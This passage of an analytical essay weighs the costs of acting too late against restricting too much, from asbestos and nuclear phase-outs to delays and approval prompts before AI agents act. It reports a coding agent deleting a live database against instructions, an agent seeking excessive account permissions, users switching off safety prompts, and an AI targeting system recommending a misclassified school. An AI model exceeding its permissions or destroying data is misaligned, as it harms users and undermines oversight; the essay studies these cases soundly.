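How the methods differ depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If a mass poisoning were as bad as losing $1 trillion, officials using the lexical model or Buchak's method would choose the mild pesticide, while those using an ordinary calculation would choose the medium one. If it were as bad as losing $100 billion, only the lexical model would still favour the mild pesticide. Officials who would prefer the better harvests in that case do not want avoiding catastrophe to have absolute priority.

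## What past cases show about acting too late and restricting too much

The right level of caution also depends on which mistakes officials tend to make. Defenders of the precautionary principle point to asbestos, which governments allowed for most of a century after the first warnings. Critics point to countries that closed nuclear plants and burned coal instead, or to patients who died waiting for a drug that regulators later approved. To judge any of these cases, researchers must estimate what would have happened if officials had decided differently, and some of these estimates are much more reliable than others.

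### Asbestos and lead

The European Environment Agency published two reports, in 2001 and 2013, on cases where something harmful was wrongly allowed. Both were titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first contained 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. David Gee and Morris Greenberg wrote its chapter on asbestos, a cheap mineral fibre that resists fire.

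In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that sharp asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths at one asbestos textile factory. Britain required dust controls in 1931, but only in factories that processed asbestos, which left out the builders and shipyard workers who installed it. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked for 20 years or more in one English asbestos factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Around 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people who had only lived near the mines. The European Union did not agree to end the remaining uses of asbestos until 1999.

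The chapter's best estimate of the harm from waiting comes from the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. According to the estimate, a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the country about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims and €19 billion of the €30 billion in building and compensation costs projected for 1969 to 2030. Using 1965 is fair to the officials because it doesn't assume they should have known what scientists learned later.

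The estimate depends on long-range projections and assumes that people would have obeyed the ban and that the substitutes would have been harmless. Some substitutes may also cause cancer, and asbestos did prevent some deaths from fire. But waiting would have been the better choice only if the substitutes and additional fires had harmed about as many people as the ban would have saved. That is hard to believe, since glass wool and other insulation were already on sale.

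Waiting for proof was especially harmful because mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person inhales asbestos fibres. By the time there were enough deaths to convince everyone, many more people had already inhaled a fatal amount. A government that waits for deaths to rise before acting will be too late against any disease with such a long delay between exposure and illness.

Leaded petrol, which has a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second report, followed a similar course. In 1924 several American workers who made the lead additive became delirious and died. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. Industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The committee's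 decision to wait might have been reasonable if independent scientists had done the research it asked for.

### Japan's reactors

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compares regions with large and small price increases. It finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

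A 2019 version of the paper estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which had 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country had the same rate of extra deaths, the total would be about 4,600. The 2019 version also stressed that higher prices had killed more people than the accident, whose known deaths came mainly from the evacuation. This doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could not undo the accident. Judging the shutdown requires comparing the deaths from higher prices with the deaths that another accident would have caused, multiplied by the chance of one.

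Official campaigns to save power, as well as prices, led people to use less electricity. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The effects of prices and campaigns are difficult to separate, though the shutdown led to both. The government could have prevented some of the deaths without restarting a reactor, for instance by helping old people with their electricity bills.

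### Germany's reactors

Germany responded to Fukushima by closing eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the rest by April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated the effect of the early closures. A machine learning model was trained on hourly records from German power plants to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions, then run with and without the closures. The records covered 2010 to 2019, and the results allowed for the extra wind and solar power that the phase-out encouraged (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*).

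Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution, but their January 2020 working paper put it at about $12 billion a year. Later that year, Jarvis (2020), in *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, put it at about €3 billion. That estimate ranged from €1 billion to €8 billion, depending on the assumed value of avoiding damage to health and how much renewable power Germany was assumed to have built anyway.

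According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the working paper valued the damage from local pollution at $8.7 billion a year. That is roughly $8 million for each of the 1,100 deaths. A lower value per death would reduce the estimated cost of the phase-out but not the number of deaths.

The closures also made a nuclear accident less likely, and that benefit has to be weighed against their estimated cost. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,000 years, and two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, had spread dangerous amounts of radioactivity over a wide area. At that rate, ten German reactors would have one such accident every 700 years. For avoiding that risk to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, an accident would have to cost about €2.1 trillion to €5.6 trillion. Germany's economic output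 in 2011 was about €2.7 trillion. Two accidents are too few for a reliable rate, and closing the reactors also avoided some nuclear waste, but the accident would have to be costly enough to support the economists' view that the phase-out did more harm than good in those years.

Researchers have since disagreed about how long the harm lasted. In *Nuclear phase-out*, Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) compared Germany with a synthetic control, a weighted average of European countries that kept their nuclear plants, with weights chosen to match Germany's emissions before the closures. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels then ran above those of the synthetic control for about six years. The gap began to narrow in 2017 and had closed by 2023, mainly because Germany built so much renewable power. An earlier study by Renuart and Li used the same method and found a lasting gap,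 but its data ended in 2019 and included emissions from other sources, such as cement works.

This method may make the phase-out look less harmful than it was. It assumes that the closures did not affect the comparison countries, but Germany replaced some of its nuclear power with imports. If its neighbours burned more coal or gas to supply them, the twin's emissions would be too high and the gap too small. Also, although Germany had caught up with similar countries by 2023, it could have burned less coal that year if it had kept the reactors and built the same wind and solar plants. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate that fossil fuels would have supplied about 27% of its electricity without the closures, whereas the reported figure for 2023 was 47%.

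The main question is therefore whether Germany would have built the same wind and solar plants without the phase-out. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) argues that the phase-out greatly accelerated investment in renewables, which also made them cheaper for the rest of the world, and that it is therefore wrong to blame the phase-out for higher emissions. Cheaper solar panels were a real benefit, and analysts who weigh risks often overlook such benefits. But the argument is incomplete without an estimate of how much of the fall in price was due to closing reactors, because Germany had already been subsidising solar power for a decade before Fukushima.

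Assumptions about what the reactors would have replaced also explain why estimated death tolls vary so much. Pineda and colleagues attribute 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the phase-out. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a campaign group's report, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Both work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes. The two sources therefore differ mainly on how much pollution the reactors would have prevented, and over what period, and much less on how deadly that pollution is.

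### Waiting for new medicines

Researchers have estimated the harm from both errors under a single law on new medicines. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees, use the money to hire more reviewers and aim for fixed deadlines. Reviews then became much faster.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues compared the actual speed of drug approval with the speed they would have expected without the law. They used drug sales to estimate how much people gained from earlier access, and found a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they estimated that drugs submitted in this period and later withdrawn by companies for safety reasons took away no more than about 56,000 years of life. By these estimates, faster approval did at least two and a half times as much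 good as harm.

The gain is less certain than it sounds, because the economists inferred it from what people and insurers paid and did not observe anyone living longer. The figure for harm also leaves out dangerous side effects of drugs that stayed on sale. Another 2008 study, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. This suggests that deadlines sometimes made reviewers rush, though the FDA disputed the data.

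The case against slow approval is still strong, but it mainly concerns the time applications spend waiting for review. Before 1992, applications often waited because the FDA had too few reviewers. Hiring more of them shortened the wait without lowering the standard of evidence. The study does not show that patients would benefit if the FDA required less evidence.

Demanding proof of safety can protect people from dangers that regulators don't yet know about. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. Her early worries included nerve damage in adults, but she did not yet know that the drug caused severe birth defects when women took it in early pregnancy. Doctors in Germany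 and Australia discovered this while she waited. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but fewer than 20 in the United States, where the company had only distributed samples.

### Golden rice

Golden rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, so critics of precaution often treat opposition to the rice as a deadly mistake. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because it had not introduced the rice.

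Their comparison assumes that golden rice was ready for farmers soon after 2000. The first version, announced that year, contained too little beta-carotene to make much difference, and a far richer one followed in 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue in *Disembedding grain* (2017) that this work largely explains the slow progress. In trials in the Philippines, for example, early lines yielded less than the local rice. If the rice was not ready, immediate approval would not have saved those years of life.

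On the other hand, strict rules probably slowed the breeding. Researchers needed permission for each field trial, and in 2013 protesters destroyed one of the trial plots in the Philippines. The Philippine government approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, citing the precautionary approach. It is more reasonable to blame precaution for any health benefits lost since 2021. The size of that loss depends on how many deficient families would eat the rice and whether vitamin capsules reach them anyway, so a large figure for India in the early 2000s is little help in estimating it.

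### Counting false alarms

All the cases in the first *Late lessons* report involved harm from waiting to act. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation.

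Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and finally at individual studies. If the reviews disagreed without a good explanation, they generally rejected the claim of a false alarm.

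Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The table gives an example of each kind of rejected case.

| Reason for rejection | Example | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Acid rain | It damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Evidence unsettled | Mobile phones and cancer | Reviews found little sign of harm within ten years but could not rule it out over longer periods |
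| No regulation | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism | Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine |
| Risk defined too narrowly | Nuclear power | Critics ignored radioactive waste and financial risk |
| Risk-risk tradeoff | Nitrites in cured meat | They can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism, so the US government reduced them without banning them |

Hansen and Tickner's review is good evidence that critics had used the term "false alarm" carelessly. They suspect that some of the misuse was deliberate, since leaked documents show companies recruiting scientists to cast doubt on evidence of harm. But they go too far in concluding that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their tests make it hard for any case to qualify as a false alarm, and they count unsettled cases against the critics, though these might later prove to be false alarms.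 A 2024 review for the World Health Organization, for instance, found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten or more years of use. Among the cases with a clear verdict, about one in eight was a false alarm (four, compared with about 29 real risks).

The tests also miss regulations that respond to a real risk but do more harm than good. The arsenic limit might be one if the lowest estimate of the lives it saves is right, and the German phase-out is probably another. Nobody doubts that arsenic is poisonous or that reactors can have accidents, so neither case could count as a false alarm. Excluding alarms that led to no regulation also leaves out harm, such as the harm to children whose parents refused the vaccine.

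The four genuine false alarms were a label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, official reluctance to allow irradiated food, extra planting of maize against a blight that proved mild, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. The swine flu campaign is the most instructive because people died from it. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December the authorities knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people, and six of the patients had died. The campaign and the lawsuits that followed cost over $200 million.

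There was a reasonable case for the decision. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. Ford asked Congress for $135 million. If the vaccine could have prevented half the cost of a similar pandemic, the spending was worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above about 7%, and many experts thought it was higher. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives.

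Officials missed a better option when one member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea. Supporters of immediate vaccination thought, with some reason, that distribution would take too long, because in 1957 the flu had spread before most of the vaccine reached anyone. By the time the injections began in October, the new virus had not caused another outbreak, and two studies had suggested that it was mild.

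### Europe and the United States

Wiener and Michael Rogers found in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (2002) that neither was more precautionary overall, though both sides of the debate often treat Europe as the more cautious of the two. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef. The United States was stricter about approving new drugs and about blood donors who might carry the human form of mad cow disease. Comparing the health and wealth of the two therefore may not show whether precaution works better.

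Because a few well-known cases may be unrepresentative, James Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) and drew 100 at random. For each risk, they judged whether Europe or the United States had regulated more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but for most risks the relative position did not change.

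This comparison is the best evidence on how common precaution is because it uses a random sample of risks rather than cases chosen to prove a point. However, it measures only how strict the rules are, and it gives a minor risk the same weight as a deadly one. It shows that neither place is an example of a generally precautionary or permissive society, but it does not show which side made the right decision about any of the 100 risks.

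### Why the cases do not add up to a verdict

No similar random sample exists for the harm done by each kind of error. The European Environment Agency chose its cases because the warnings had proved right, and critics of regulation chose theirs because they thought precaution had failed. Comparing the death totals from the two collections would mostly measure how hard each side had searched for cases.

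The victims of restricting too much are also hard to identify. A patient who dies because a useful drug is still under review looks like any other patient who dies of the disease. Nobody can name the Germans killed by the extra coal smoke, and an old person who died in a cold Japanese flat probably had heart trouble as well. Victims of wrongly allowing something can be just as hard to identify at first. A man who breathed asbestos in 1950 might not have fallen ill until 1985, and his doctor might then have blamed his smoking. So which error seems worse can depend on how long researchers have been looking.

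Successful precautions are even harder to count, because the disasters they prevented never happened. The effect of keeping thalidomide off the American market is clear only because other countries sold it. When every country takes the same precaution, researchers have to rely on simulation. Paul Newman and colleagues did this in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if countries had kept increasing their use of the chemicals.

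None of these cases involved a threat to humanity's survival. Asbestos has killed many people, but governments could study the deaths and eventually ban it. A record of ordinary harms may also be a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose that taking a precaution always causes 100 deaths, and that skipping it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. The precaution is clearly worthwhile, because skipping it causes 10,000 deaths on average. But if officials skipped it 100 times, there would be about a 90% chance that no catastrophe occurred, and historians would conclude that the precaution would only have done harm. If officials instead repeatedly banned a technology that had a small chance of saving 10 million people, historians would make the opposite mistake and judge precaution too favorably.

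## What a delay before an AI acts can prevent and what it can cost

Governments took decades to act on asbestos, whereas a delay before an AI carries out an order might last a minute or a day. The evidence about such short delays comes mostly from trading firms, software companies and hospitals, and since February 2026 from a war. The most important cases are those in which the machine does what people told it to do, but the order or the information behind it is wrong.

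### How waiting catches a mistake

A delay prevents harm only if something exposes the mistake before the AI acts. This can happen in four main ways, which the table applies to the hospital administrator who orders the deletion of old patient files.

| What exposes the mistake | In the hospital | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The principal reconsiders | The administrator rereads the order and looks up the rules | A reason to look again, such as a list of what the AI will delete |
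| New information arrives | A lawyer answers last week's question about the rules | Information already on its way, and someone who connects it with the order |
| Someone else objects | A records clerk sees that the order is wrong | A clerk who knows of the order, understands the rules and can stop it |
| A partial result looks wrong | After 50 deletions, a doctor cannot find a patient's file | An AI that works in stages, and someone who notices between them |

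Each route depends on several steps, so it fails more often than any one of them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a clerk reads the order during the wait, a 50% chance that a clerk who reads it spots the error, and an 80% chance that the administrator then listens. The wait would prevent 24% of mistaken deletions. A longer wait helps only if it raises one of these three probabilities. For example, if clerks read orders only on weekday mornings, a two-day wait that starts on Friday afternoon ends before anyone sees the order.

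The fourth route is to let the machine start slowly. In February 2017 an Amazon engineer meant to take a few servers out of service, mistyped the command and removed far more, which disrupted many websites for about four hours. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any command that would leave too few running. A slow start is useful only if the early damage is small and visible. Doctors might not notice for months that a file has been deleted, and nobody can carry out a missile strike gradually.

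### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

One of the best-documented losses from fast execution predates today's AI. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's technicians began installing new code on eight servers on 27 July. One technician missed the eighth server, which still held old, faulty code. When customers' orders reached that server on 1 August, it kept buying and selling shares after it had filled the orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

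Knight had plenty of time to find the error. Several days passed between the first installation and the first trade, but no second technician checked the servers. On the morning trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them. Another hour and a half would not have helped unless someone had opened the e-mails. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the loss.

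Once trading began, each minute of delay cost Knight an average of about $10 million. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. They needed to disconnect the system immediately and then take their time over the repair, but Knight had no procedure for doing so.

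An automatic limit would have stopped the trading faster than any person could. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop the trading. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace they would have passed that limit in about a second. Unlike a compulsory wait, which would slow every order, a limit like this does not affect ordinary ones.

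The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to a $12 million penalty, the first under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. The case is only a partial parallel, because nobody at Knight gave a mistaken order to an AI. It is still good evidence that speed can turn a small oversight into an enormous loss, and that spare time doesn't help when nobody is responsible for checking for problems.

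### Errors by the user and errors by the agent

Some well-known accidents with AI agents happened because the agent disobeyed its instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin later restored the data. A delay might have prevented the deletion, but an obedient agent would have left the database alone, so the case doesn't support slowing down agents that follow instructions.

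In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tries to separate the two kinds of error. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode is an automated check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. In one incident that the check stopped inside the company, a user made a sound request for read-only access to billing records, but Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account.

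Researchers at the company then looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

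The comparison leaves out harm from actions that users requested, which is the kind of harm that slowing an obedient AI is meant to prevent. A check on whether an action matches the user's intentions will tend to allow a mistaken order, because the administrator does want the files deleted. Anthropic's check also looks for destructive and irreversible actions, and organisations can add rules that block certain actions even when a user requests them. A hospital could use such a rule to stop mass deletions, but only if someone anticipated the need for it.

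### The school in Minab

The deadliest recent case is also the hardest to interpret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry.

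The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2016 that show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the change, but in a tool that had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several times and never corrected the entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. More than six years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, but that time protected nobody. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the list for so long.

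A much shorter delay might have worked, because a later warning reached people who could act on it. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had been warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed rechecking. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings because they did not want to hold up the lists at the start of the war, as Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays. The commanders could have held back the doubtful sites and struck the others. A building cannot move, unlike a missile launcher, so postponing any one of these strikes by a day would probably have done little harm. The total harm from postponing them would have depended on how many targets the warnings covered.

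Most of the checking could also have been done before the war, without delaying anything. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would occupy about 42 people for 24 hours, which is a lot of work on the first day of a campaign but very little for a military that has kept a target list for years.

Accounts of AI's role in the school strike have shifted. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that includes Claude. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the platform helped them strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former officers.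 On this account, people would have looked at the site again in the day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared old and new images. Albergotti adds that an AI comparing the images, or a simple internet search, might have found the school.

By September the emphasis had changed. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's inquiry had found rushed timetables and heavy reliance on AI, as well as old intelligence and a wrong classification of the site. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The earlier and later accounts can both be true, since a system that draws on a faulty database can recommend the wrong targets.

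Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He still believed that the military had obeyed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision." The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that nobody can be sure of this without knowing how the models were used. Albergotti found no sign that Palantir or the military wanted to take people out of these decisions altogether. But a human decision is a weak safeguard if the human has almost no time to make it, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small."

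The public still does not know how much Maven's recommendation influenced the decision, or whether officers carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. It is also unclear whether a reviewer with one more day would have found the analyst's note. Until the inquiry is published, Minab is better evidence about the danger of ignoring warnings than about the speed of AI. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

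### What people do with a confirmation prompt

In everyday AI products, an execution delay is usually a prompt that asks the user to approve an action. OpenAI trained Operator, an agent it released in January 2025 to use websites on people's behalf, to ask before completing a purchase or sending an e-mail. In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Claude Code originally went much further and asked before it changed any file or ran any command.

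Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 hired professional testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers rejected it. The table compares their decisions with those of the automated check on the same commands.

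| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check caught 89% of the commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no data of their own at stake, so people at work may do better. Still, the company recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the experiment gives little reason to think an ordinary prompt is enough for that.

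Habit explains some of the failure. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Asking less often would therefore help only a little, because even early in a session testers missed about five out of six.

What users are asked to approve may matter more. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, because many may have wanted the work done differently. A plan comes once, in language the user can follow. An administrator is more likely to notice "this will delete 40,000 files, including 6,000 from patients under treatment" than a line of code.

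None of these figures measures how often people withdraw a mistaken order of their own. The testers were judging a command that appeared to come from the AI. Somebody who has just ordered a deletion has already decided it is a good idea, and will probably answer an immediate "Are you sure?" with yes. Asking the next morning, or asking someone else, is more likely to reveal the mistake.

### Lost work and switching off

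Approval prompts also take time. If an agent asks for approval 200 times in a day and the user takes 30 seconds to answer each request, the agent is idle for an hour and 40 minutes. If the user is at lunch, it may wait an hour for approval of a harmless command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls asking every time a "safe default" but says that it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. The company reports that business users who adopted the automated check produced about 25% more proposed code changes. That figure is at best a rough guide to how much the prompts had slowed work, because the most enthusiastic users may have adopted the check first and more changes are not always better.

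Users often remove delays they dislike. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with every permission prompt switched off, and 62% of users had at some point done this or told Claude not to ask again about commands. Almost half had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to let nearly anything through. The setting that removes all prompts has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as unsafe in most situations. The article says that "approval fatigue" makes people inattentive to the prompts they do see.

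Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a more selective approach. Engineers at the company hated "babysitting approval prompts", but its lawyers and security staff thought removing them was too dangerous. One engineer now relies on the automated check when writing code, but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews colleagues' work.

In Graham and Wiener's fourfold table, a move to a less careful tool is a risk offset, because the danger of mistaken orders returns for the same people. Such moves can cancel much of the benefit of a strict rule. Suppose a day's wait would catch half of all mistaken orders, but 60% of users switch to a product without one. The wait then catches only 20% of the mistakes. A lighter check that catches 30% and drives nobody away would prevent more harm. The problem is worse for products that people choose for themselves than for those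 used in a hospital, which can forbid its staff to switch.

### When the harm grows during the wait

Some computer attacks spread faster than anyone can approve a response. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. At first the number doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines. At that initial rate, a defender who waited one minute would face more than 100 times as many infected machines. If a hospital's security staff tell an AI to cut off an infected server, a five-minute wait for a second signature could make the order useless.

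Few attacks move that quickly, and some intruders spend weeks inside a network, so a delay of a few minutes would hardly matter. Staff can reconnect a server that the AI disconnected by mistake, but they may not be able to recover one that it wiped. The AI could therefore disconnect the server at once and wait before wiping it, the same order that Knight needed. In a hospital, disconnecting a server can also be dangerous, because doctors may lose access to records in the middle of treatment. Managers would do better to decide in advance which machines the AI may disconnect without asking.

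Stock exchanges have long used deliberate pauses, with mixed results. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and the authorities suspended the rule.

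In a 1994 study, the economists Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared trading halts in individual New York stocks with similar price movements that had not led to a halt. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher and prices were 50% to 115% more volatile than after the similar movements. Some of the difference may arise because exchanges tend to halt a stock when the news about it is especially dramatic, though the economists tried to allow for this.

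These findings apply only in part to a single hospital's order, which does not set off a race among investors. But hospital staff can also try to avoid a halt, much as investors rush to act before one. If staff know that the AI holds any order to delete more than 1,000 files, they can send several orders to delete 999 each.

Medicine offers a more direct test, because one experiment measured both what a delay prevented and what problems it caused. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues studied doctors who tried to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. The hospital's computer blocked the order for a randomly chosen half of the doctors, who generally had to telephone the pharmacy if they still wanted the combination. These doctors gave it up 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. But the block also delayed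 treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, so the researchers ended the trial early. They counted orders rather than injuries, so the trial could not show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused.

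## Which AI instructions each view would slow

Sunstein, Graham, Wiener, Gardiner and the philosophers behind the lexical model do not appear to have written about how quickly an obedient AI should carry out an order, so any view attributed to them on this question is an inference from their principles.

Some published arguments come close to a precautionary case for slowing AI-executed instructions. In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), Sunstein writes that asking people whether they are sure they want to delete a file "can be an excellent idea." Citing Gardiner, he adds that a little inconvenience may make sense as protection against the worst outcomes when costs and benefits are hard to specify. But he was discussing websites and security questions. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* recommends "speed bumps" for people who use generative AI, mainly so that they think harder about what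 it produces. Tokson applied maximin to AI, but to argue for regulating the technology.

### When a wait is worthwhile

A simple test makes the four views easier to compare. It is an ordinary expected-value comparison, like the one Wiener uses to decide whether to spend longer studying a side effect. Delaying an order by a time *t* is worthwhile when:

*p* × *q*(*t*) × *H* > *c*(*t*) + *d*(*t*)

- *p* is the chance that the order is a mistake.
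- *q*(*t*) is the chance that a wait of that length reveals the mistake in time to stop it.
- *H* is the harm from the mistake that nobody could undo.
- *c*(*t*) is the ordinary cost of waiting, such as lost staff time.
- *d*(*t*) is the expected harm that the wait causes.

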